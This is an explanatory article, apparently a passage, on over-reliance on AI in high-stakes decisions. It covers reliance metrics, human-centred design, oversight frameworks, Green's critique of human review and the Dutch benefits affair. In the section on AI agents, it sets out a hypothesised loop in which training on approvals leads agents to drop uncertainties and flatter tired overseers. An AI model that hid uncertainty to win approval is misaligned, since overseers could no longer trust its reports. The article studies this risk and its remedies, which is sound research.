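# Over-reliance on AI systems and the case for human-centred design in high-stakes decisions

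## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. It matters most in high-stakes decisions, which can seriously affect a person's liberty, health, livelihood or legal rights. Examples include decisions about arrests, diagnoses, jobs, loans and welfare benefits. In many such cases, a person makes the final decision but starts from what a machine has recognised or recommended. Psychologists studied the problem in automated aircraft cockpits long before software was used to read X-rays or rank job applicants, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

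A doctor reading a mammogram has to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. An AI system can enter that decision at several points. It can recognise something, by marking a patch of tissue on the image; score the case, by giving a probability of cancer; recommend recall or no recall; or act subject to approval, by filing the scan as normal unless the doctor objects. These points roughly match the four stages of human information processing that Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use to describe levels of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The later the system enters, the less reasoning the doctor has to do before agreeing with it.

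A decision process has a human in the loop when a person must make or approve each decision. Human oversight is the broader term, and covers any case in which people are assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene to prevent harm.

### Two directions of error

The doctor can also err by rejecting the system's output when it is right, which is called under-reliance. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point to research on people who avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human judgement. Appropriate reliance means recognising whether the advice is right and following it only when it is. An override, a decision to depart from the system's recommendation, can therefore prevent a mistake or cause one.

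Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgement. It is one possible cause of over-reliance, but over-reliance can occur without it. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that automation bias requires accessible evidence against the system's cue. A doctor who accepts a wrong reading of a scan that shows no sign of the error has over-relied without showing automation bias in this sense. The researchers also distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which people know of it and follow the system anyway. The weak form looks like negligence and the strong form like deference, so a remedy for one may do little for the other. For example, a prompt to check the image does not help a doctor who has checked it and still defers.

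Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link it to multitasking, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Romeo and Conti use "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably, but complacency describes how someone monitors a system, while automation bias describes how they weigh evidence.

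Both can lead to errors of commission, where the user follows a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, where the user misses something the system did not flag. For example, a doctor might recall a healthy woman because the system marked a harmless shadow, or overlook a tumour because the system marked nothing.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds with 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the instruments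 contradicted it. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events overall, compared with 83.7 for those without it, because the aid helped on the events it got right. A system can therefore improve overall accuracy and still cause mistakes that people would not have made alone.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Most of this literature borrows its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes it as the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex to understand fully.

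Trust alone does not determine whether people follow advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect it. The students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

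Questionnaires are therefore a weak substitute for watching what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation between them. Definitions of over-reliance accordingly focus on conduct. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), most describe it as unintentional, arising when trust or expectations do not fit the system, and producing measurable failures of judgement or oversight.

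### Counting the errors in 100 cases

Suppose the system reads 100 mammograms and is right on 90 of them. The doctor accepts 4 of its 10 wrong answers and rejects 9 of its 90 right ones. Over-reliance is then 4 out of 10, or 40%, and under-reliance is 9 out of 90, or 10%.

The percentages have different bases, so the larger one does not necessarily mean more wrong decisions. Here over-reliance leads to four wrong decisions and under-reliance to nine. The doctor is right on 87 scans, having accepted 81 right answers and corrected 6 wrong ones (on a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong answer gives the right one). The system alone would have been right on 90. These counts do not reflect the harm of each mistake, and a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall.

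A single combined score for appropriate reliance can hide how often people follow wrong advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations showed no sign of helping participants catch the system's errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

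### Recording the person's own answer first

The 40% figure has a gap in it. Perhaps the doctor would have misread some of those four scans without any help from the system. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking for an answer before the advice appears, then letting the person revise it. Suppose the doctor in the example had worked this way:

| | System right (90 scans) | System wrong (10 scans) |
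|---|---|---|
| Doctor's first answer matched the system's | 78 | 2 |
| Doctor disagreed, then switched to the system's answer | 3 | 2 |
| Doctor disagreed and kept the first answer | 9 | 6 |

Two stricter measures use only the cases of initial disagreement. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write them as simple fractions:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to right advice after an initial error. The doctor started out wrong on 12 scans where the system was right, and switched on 3 of them: 25%.
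- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer against wrong advice. The doctor started out right on 8 scans where the system was wrong, and held firm on 6: 75%.

So the system's advice led the doctor to abandon a right answer twice, not four times. Schemmer and colleagues see the difference as partly ethical, because a person misled by an AI system is in a different position from one who could not have solved the case anyway.

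The table also shows the difference between two standards of success, augmentation and synergy. Augmentation means that a person with an AI system performs better than the person alone, while synergy means that the pair performs better than either alone. The doctor's first answers were right on 86 scans and the final answers on 87, which is augmentation. It is not synergy, because the system alone was right on 90.

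Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw advice without explanations switched to right advice after an initial error 29.6% of the time, and kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time. The researchers read the second figure as evidence that people could recognise bad advice. That is doubtful, because participants also kept a wrong answer against right advice about 70% of the time. They seem mostly to have kept their first answer whatever the advice. Because the task was close to guesswork (55.5% correct before advice) and the researchers had picked reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time, these percentages should not be applied to hospitals.

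Schoeffer and colleagues warn that asking for an answer first may anchor people on their initial guess, and that many real workplaces show the advice from the start. Even so, asking first has become the usual method. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a procedure of this kind. Twenty of the 22 also relied on novices, often crowd workers, so the measures have been tested more thoroughly than their relevance to doctors or judges has.

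### Why agreement is a poor measure

Organisations can most easily count how often their staff agree with the system, but this can make reliance look heavier than it was. In the example, the doctor agreed with the system on 85 of 100 scans, but had already reached the same answer on 80 of them. The doctor switched on only 5 of the 20 initial disagreements, and this switch rate of 25% combines three good changes of mind with two bad ones. Raees and Papangelis criticise both measures for ignoring whether the advice was correct.

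Schoeffer and colleagues show that how often a person follows a system's advice is a poor measure of the quality of their decisions. If a system is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its advice, final accuracy on yes-or-no questions can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person overrides. For the mammograms, a doctor who accepts 85% of the answers from a system that is 90% accurate can make between 75 and 95 correct decisions out of 100. Fifteen overrides made at random would give 78 on average. The doctor got 87 right, which shows some skill at choosing which answers to override, but the system alone would have got 90.

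The same mathematics gives a minimum acceptance rate. If a system is *a* percent accurate, a person who accepts less than 2*a* − 100 percent of its answers must do worse than the system alone. For a system that is 90% accurate, the minimum is 80%. A person who accepts more than the minimum can do better than the system, but is not guaranteed to.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual case-by-case definition. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and over-reliance as following it more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. In the example, the doctor followed the system in 5 of 20 disagreements. If the scans always held enough information to show who was right, a rational reader would have followed it in 12. The doctor would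 therefore count as *under*-relying by this definition, despite having accepted 40% of the system's wrong answers.

Their method then splits the lost performance in two. The rational reader would get 98 scans right. A reader who followed the system only five times, but always in the right cases, would get 91. Following the system too seldom therefore accounts for seven of the 11 correct answers lost between the ideal 98 and the doctor's 87, and following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other four. This split helps in choosing a remedy. Telling people how accurate the system is may correct their general beliefs about it. If they have trouble judging when to follow it, a better display may help, or cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they can accept a recommendation.

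Their objection is persuasive when the person cannot detect the system's errors. A doctor who is less accurate than the system and cannot tell its good readings from its bad ones does best by following it every time, yet the simple count records over-reliance whenever the system is wrong. The count is still useful because it shows how many of the system's mistakes the person accepts, whoever is to blame. But all of these measures require a known right answer, which is hard to get in hiring because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

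### Four answers to the problem

The first answer is human-centred design, which means building a system around the needs, limits and rights of its users and the people it affects, testing it with them, and arranging the work so that people can catch its errors. A second, more sceptical answer is that organisations should stop relying on human reviewers as the safeguard and find protection elsewhere. A third is to let a system decide alone once it is accurate enough. In the mammogram example, this would raise the score from 87 to 90, but six mistakes that the doctor caught would go uncorrected. The fourth is to give people a right to a human decision, as some laws already do in part.

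These positions part ways on several questions of fact:

- How often do people follow wrong or biased advice, and why?
- Do human checks stop a false face match from becoming an arrest?
- Does regular use of AI cause deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided?
- Does a person with an AI system decide better than the system alone?
- Can changes to screens, working routines or the system's own manner of answering reduce over-reliance?

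If such changes work well, the case for design gets stronger. If they fail, and people rarely improve on the system, keeping a reviewer to improve accuracy becomes harder to defend. The argument for a right to a human decision depends less on the scores, because it also concerns what an institution owes the person whose case it decides. Deskilling would still matter to that argument, since a human decision is worth less if the human can no longer make it without the machine.

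## The case for designing AI systems around the people who decide

Supporters of human-centred design point out that over-reliance follows patterns. In Skitka's flying study, students with an automated aid had been warned that it could be wrong, but they still made errors that students without it rarely made. If careful people make the same mistake in the same circumstances, it makes more sense to change the circumstances than to try to change the people. A software company decides what appears on the screen first and an employer decides how many cases a reviewer must clear in an hour, and both could decide differently.

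Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats deadly "human mistakes" as design failures. His examples include the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, whose designers believed that its automatic control system could not fail, although it depended on a single sensor. They left the system out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch it off, so advising those pilots to stay vigilant would have helped little. Working conditions can cause similar problems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

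For the argument to hold, over-reliance must be preventable as well as predictable, and that is harder to establish. People might depend too heavily on a usually reliable machine under any arrangement that still saves them time, and only experiments on particular remedies can show whether they would.

### The design cycle

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for human-centred design, numbered 9241-210. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) covers computer-based systems of every kind, from vending machines to industrial controls, and ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. It has four activities, shown here with the mammogram tool as an example:

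1. Understand the context of use. The team finds out who reads the scans, how many they read in a session and how often colleagues interrupt them.
2. Specify the requirements. One might be that doctors can form their own view before the system's marks appear.
3. Produce designs, starting with paper sketches and moving on to working prototypes.
4. Evaluate the designs against the requirements with real users, and keep monitoring after release.

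The team then uses the results to decide which steps to repeat. ISO recommends repeating steps because many needs emerge only when people react to a proposed solution. Its other principles are that users take part throughout, the design covers the whole experience of using the system, and the team combines several kinds of expertise.

The human-centred design cycle does not specifically target over-reliance. ISO measures usability by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, which can conflict. For example, doctors might be most satisfied with a quick, confident tool whose errors they rarely notice. A team that follows the cycle will reduce over-reliance only if it makes this a requirement and tests the tool on cases where its output is wrong.

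In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to oversight. They ran workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had experience of grading. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. One participant blamed the layout, which looked so much like an ordinary pile of exams that they started grading out of habit.

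The participants then designed new screens on paper. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, so that overseers could concentrate on a subset such as borderline fails. Two groups removed the accept-or-reject choice for each test because it encouraged people to re-grade everything. But some also wanted a chatbot with a human name, or a penguin that danced when a student wrote a good answer. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like system could increase bias, so users do not always ask for what would help them catch errors. Nobody tested whether the new screens helped people find more of the system's mistakes.

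### The people on the other side of the decision

ISO uses the term "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never operate it, such as a woman awaiting a mammogram result or a job applicant. ISO tells designers to identify these groups and take them into account, though its principle of active involvement applies to users.

Value-sensitive design gives a larger role to people who are affected by a system but do not use it. Batya Friedman and colleagues, who began developing the approach in the 1990s, call them indirect stakeholders. The approach combines conceptual work on which values are at stake and for whom, empirical work on what those people experience and want, and technical work on how particular features help or hinder those values.

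Gaube and colleagues use a hiring example to show how a value such as equal treatment can be tested. In their scenario, applicants record answers to interview questions. One part of the system transcribes the answers, and another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and a bad transcript can lower the score. Testing for equal treatment therefore means measuring the word error rate in each transcript, the audio quality, and shifts in scores between groups of applicants. When a warning appears, the hiring manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician watching the group figures can stop the scoring.

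A test also needs a threshold, which the example does not give. An employer might decide that error rates for native and non-native speakers may differ by at most two percentage points, so a system with rates of 4% and 9% would fail. A system that passed could still score applicants unfairly, because the scoring part could have learned old prejudices from data on earlier applicants even if every transcript were perfect. Comparing scores between groups can reveal such a problem, but somebody still has to make a moral judgement about which differences are unjust. Applicants have an interest in that judgement, but the example leaves it to compliance officers alone. Gaube and colleagues do, however, suggest using their method in participatory workshops.

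### High automation with high human control

A common objection to keeping people in charge is that it wastes the machine's capabilities. In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation that encourages this view, because each step up takes some control away from the person. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the human.

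Shneiderman argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions, and that designers can often have plenty of both:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Surgical robots that let surgeons make finer cuts |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

He thinks designers need high levels of both human control and automation for complex and poorly understood tasks, but not for every system. An airbag must act before anyone could approve it, and a pianist wants to do the playing.

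Either dimension can also go too far. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the two dangers as over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's example of over-automation is the 737 MAX. As safeguards against over-control, he cites systems that stop train drivers from taking curves too fast and ignition locks that keep drunk drivers off the road. He also expects people to supervise less as designs prove reliable on standardised tasks, which is a partial concession to those who would let accurate systems decide alone.

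Shneiderman argues from examples and does not measure either dimension. The examples show that the combination is possible, but they fit some tools better than others. A surgeon guiding a robot sees the effect of each movement, whereas a doctor who receives a recommendation can accept or reject it but may have no way of seeing that it is wrong. The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they had accurate instruments and were completely free to disagree. Control over a recommendation system therefore has to include the means to recognise a bad recommendation. Shneiderman sees an advantage in medicine and law, where people may have time to reflect or consult a colleague.

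### A framework for oversight

Gaube and colleagues try to specify what such control would require. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar in Germany that brought together computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity intended to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which people intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so the presence of a reviewer is not enough to show that it works.

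The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the people who oversee that work, with their own tools, duties and rules. They monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene in a continuous loop.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three levels. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the work. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can fill several of these roles.

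They also set three standards of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last:

- Handover: a person safely takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- Error detection: a person notices bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- Synergy: a person also accepts the good outputs, so that the pair outperforms either alone.

The doctor in the mammogram example caught some of the system's errors but fell short of synergy. Even so, most people would probably say the doctor reduced harm if the six corrections all caught cancers that the system had missed and the nine wrong overrides all led to unnecessary recalls. An organisation therefore has to choose its standard, and decide how much each kind of error matters, before it can say whether oversight is working.

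### Following a missed brain bleed

Gaube and colleagues illustrate the framework with a hospital where an AI system examines CT scans of the head. The system highlights suspicious regions, gives a probability of bleeding, moves suspected cases up the reading list and drafts wording for the report. A radiologist interprets the scan and signs the report. The system is less reliable when the patient moved during the scan, has had surgery or was scanned on an unfamiliar machine.

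Suppose the system finds nothing in the scan of a patient who is bleeding. At the real-time level, the radiologist compares the output with the image, earlier scans and the patient's symptoms. If these conflict, the radiologist can look again, ask for a second opinion, override the output and alert the neurosurgeons. But the system also failed to move this scan up the list, so the radiologist may open it late, and overriding the output does not recover the lost time.

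Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers deal with that delay at the systemic level. They review the records weekly or monthly, and after incidents. A single missed bleed could be bad luck, but several from the same scanner, or soon after a software update, suggest a fault. The reviewers can have the system retrained, change the order in which staff read scans, restrict the tool to certain patients or suspend it.

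Regulators and compliance officers examine audits, reports of harm and negligence claims. They can demand retraining, restrict the tool or withdraw its certification.

Each level can fail in its own way. The radiologist may be rushed or tired of false alarms. Records may be incomplete or averages may hide clinically important errors, and regulation may lag behind practice. The levels can also fail together. Systemic reviewers look for clusters of overrides and reported discrepancies, but a radiologist who accepts the system's mistake produces neither, so heavy over-reliance at the first level can make a faulty system look reliable at the second. Checking a sample of scans against patients' later diagnoses would help, because that evidence doesn't depend on the radiologist noticing the error.

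Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for brain scans, hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. The exercise supports using the template for planning, but it did not test whether a hospital using it would miss fewer brain bleeds.

### What an overseer needs

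A good organisational plan still depends on the person doing the checking. Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and colleagues summarise, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. For the radiologist, they would mean:

- Understanding: knowing enough about the scan and the system to recognise a risk and deal with it.
- Power to intervene: being able to change the report or call the surgeons.
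- Self-control: being in command of one's own conduct, which exhaustion can prevent.
- Fitting motives: wanting to do the job properly.

All four are necessary, so strengthening one cannot make up for the absence of another. A clearer explanation on the screen may improve a radiologist's understanding, but it does not offset exhaustion at the end of a double shift or pressure from a manager who penalises delays. The list is useful for diagnosing a weak arrangement, but it comes from conceptual analysis, and a hospital cannot use it to determine how much rest or knowledge is enough.

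Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. An AI agent takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out with software tools. They say that overseeing an agent takes knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Their list leaves out the overseer's motives and tiredness, but Passi and Singh address working conditions when they assign responsibility. They say builders should make an agent's work easy to inspect and constrain, and the organisations that deploy it should give overseers time, training and authority. Without these, they warn, the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures that the user could not have prevented.

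### Whether overseeing AI agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." This contradicts an assumption behind the case for design so far, that a capable overseer will stay capable under good conditions.

They argue first that nobody can test an agent against every situation in advance, or catch all its errors by reading its final output, so someone must supervise it while it works. The supervisor has to follow a fast stream of plans, tool calls and explanations while pursuing their own goal and answering repeated requests for approval. Attention fades, and approval becomes a habit. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept the supervisor's skills sharp, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in industrial automation in 1983. The supervisor is then least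 prepared for the rare failures that most require intervention.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of whom worked at the interviewers' own company. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most broke large jobs into small pieces, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest made constant monitoring less necessary. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size because the agent had written the code. These accounts show that developers were distant from the work, but they do not show that anyone's ability had declined.

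Much of the other evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who *use* AI, for example to write essays. This evidence is relevant because users of agents often oversee them as well, but it does not isolate the effect of overseeing. A radiologist who still interprets every scan is in a different position from a developer who approves AI-written code.

#### From tired approvals to training

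Mitchell and colleagues' most original claim is that weak oversight could also change the AI system. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. The loop would then run as follows:

1. A tired overseer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim.
2. The developer uses those approvals to train or select the next version.
3. The new version produces more confident summaries and gives the overseer fewer reasons to stop.
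4. Scrutiny weakens further, and the next round of approvals is an even poorer guide to quality.

Suppose an agent can present the same plan in two ways. Overseers approve the version that lists uncertainties 70% of the time and the version that omits them 90% of the time. Training on approvals would favour the second version, although the plan is no better. This can happen without any developer intending it. The risk arises whenever what overseers approve differs from what is correct, much as training on users' ratings can encourage flattery.

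Each link is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as possible and do not observe one. Developers could break it by scoring approvals against independent checks, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

#### Six groups of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies as follows:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's; prompts ask what evidence would change their mind |
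| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do without approval; review of related actions in one batch |
| Behavioural monitoring | Checks on whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same; planted errors |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in noticing one's own fading attention |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts |
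| Role design | Overseers with relevant expertise who gain nothing from approving; no targets that punish scrutiny |

Most of the remedies, including cognitive forcing, come from earlier research, and some have been tested in experiments. Two forms of monitoring are new proposals. One tracks whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether the agent's style changes as overseers tire. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the new proposals or the full set of remedies together.

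Planted errors are especially useful for measuring over-reliance because the right answer is already known. A hospital could insert false readings and count how many its radiologists accepted. The hospital would have to remove the errors before they affected a patient, and the result might not apply to errors nobody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues add that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. Managers could reuse the data to judge staff, and staff could learn to satisfy the measure without paying closer attention.

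#### The objections they answer

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. They also cite users' reports of fading attention, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The tools do differ in this way, but the evidence is too recent to show whether the effects last, so it does not rule out adaptation.

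Others say that better explanations and records will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their own remedies are tools. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, and that using them takes attention a tired overseer lacks. Their strongest reply is that better tools can't shorten an overseer's shift, because it follows from the conditions an overseer needs. A display can supply understanding, but rest and motive depend largely on the employer.

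The most far-reaching objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with human intentions. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that flexible systems serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of the time. They also note that laws and safety frameworks currently require oversight. This requirement gives organisations a reason to support their overseers, but it does not show that overseers improve decisions.

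Mitchell and colleagues also concede that early evidence suggests users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A company that sells agents therefore has a commercial reason to leave out the friction unless its customers or the law require it.

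## The case against treating a human reviewer as the safeguard

Supporters of human-centred design want to give reviewers better tools, more time and clearer authority. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments should not rely on reviewers until someone has shown that their checking works.

Green uses "human oversight" narrowly to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. The periodic reviews and audits in Gaube and colleagues' framework fall outside this definition, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. Green argues against relying on real-time oversight, and his proposed alternative, like those reviews and audits, is institutional.

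### What the policies assume

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that deal with human oversight of public-sector algorithms. He sorted them by what they ask for:

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | Most high-stakes public algorithms already have a person making the final decision, and a token reviewer is enough to escape the rule |
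| Stress human discretion | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines "meaningful", and the usual ingredients, such as explanations, do not reliably improve decisions |

Some of the laws in the top row also let people request human review of an automated decision. Green points out that people must first be subjected to the decision, learn of this right and find the means to use it.

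His evidence on discretion comes from experiments and from American courts. Judges in several places frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and the human check added bias because they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Researchers later ran an experiment with European professionals making hiring and lending decisions to test whether reviewers correct a biased system.

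The evidence is mixed. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Judges' overrides are also hard to assess, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Green also has a general reason to expect human review to fail. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. A less accurate reviewer can still be useful, as the doctor in the mammogram example was less accurate than the system but caught most of its errors because the two made different mistakes. But the doctor also changed even more right answers to wrong ones. Legislators who simply require a reviewer assume that the corrections will outweigh the damage.

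### How a weak check can do harm

Green thinks requiring human oversight does more damage than wasting some staff time, because it makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of concerns about the tool's errors and biases but allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, its errors matter and telling judges to be careful does not remove them.

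The requirement also lets agencies promote a tool as accurate, then play down its role when it is criticised. Austria's employment service praised the precision and objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics objected, the service said the algorithm was only a "second opinion" that staff would review. The algorithm and the managers who bought it then get credit for successes, while reviewers get blamed for failures. After a false face match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, both the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators.

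### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones*, and Passi and Singh apply it to overseers of AI agents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Many news reports focused on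 the pilots' confusion. A typical story did not mention until its second half that Airbus had known of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Without denying that the pilots made mistakes, Elish objects that automation had spread control among designers, managers, software and crew, while responsibility stayed with the crew. American aviation rules, for example, still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft.

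Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. She studies a few famous accidents and public perceptions of them, mainly in the United States, so her work cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly. But she identifies a risk for any organisation that appoints a reviewer without real control.

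### Green's alternative

Green would shift the main safeguard from the person handling the case to the institution that chooses the algorithm. Before using one in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to take these steps:

1. Show that the use does not cross a "red line", meaning a use that no amount of accuracy or oversight would make acceptable.
2. Assess how much individual discretion the decision needs, and how far tests show the algorithm to be accurate, fair and open to inspection.
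3. Test whether people can oversee it, first in experiments with laypeople and then with the professionals who would use it, and plan how to monitor them afterwards.
4. Publish the justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body.

Green models the last step on existing procedures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the council debates the proposal in public before approving or rejecting it.

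The second step produces these defaults:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

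Green warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse when a decision is routine and the algorithm is well tested.

The most important change is that officials would have to assume oversight does not work until they had evidence that it did. If they adopted a system without that evidence, they could not later blame a caseworker for missing its errors. Green would still hold caseworkers responsible, but only for what anyone could reasonably have expected of them.

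His test asks whether the algorithm improves human decisions, a standard known as augmentation. The doctor in the mammogram example would barely pass, despite doing worse than the system alone. An agency that wanted its reviewers to improve on the algorithm would need a stricter test, requiring the reviewer and the algorithm together to outperform the algorithm alone.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

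The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and reclaims any excess later. In 2013 the benefits office, then part of the tax authority, began using a risk model to choose applications for manual review. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model in its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each application a score from 0 to 1 based on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare. Every month, the highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers.

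One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found its use unlawful and discriminatory. The office had already dropped it in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict errors.

Caseworkers did not know why they had been given a particular file, as the tax authority confirmed in writing. The data protection authority found that caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced the score. They could examine the applicant's details, telephone the family and ask for documents, but they could not tell whether nationality had counted against someone.

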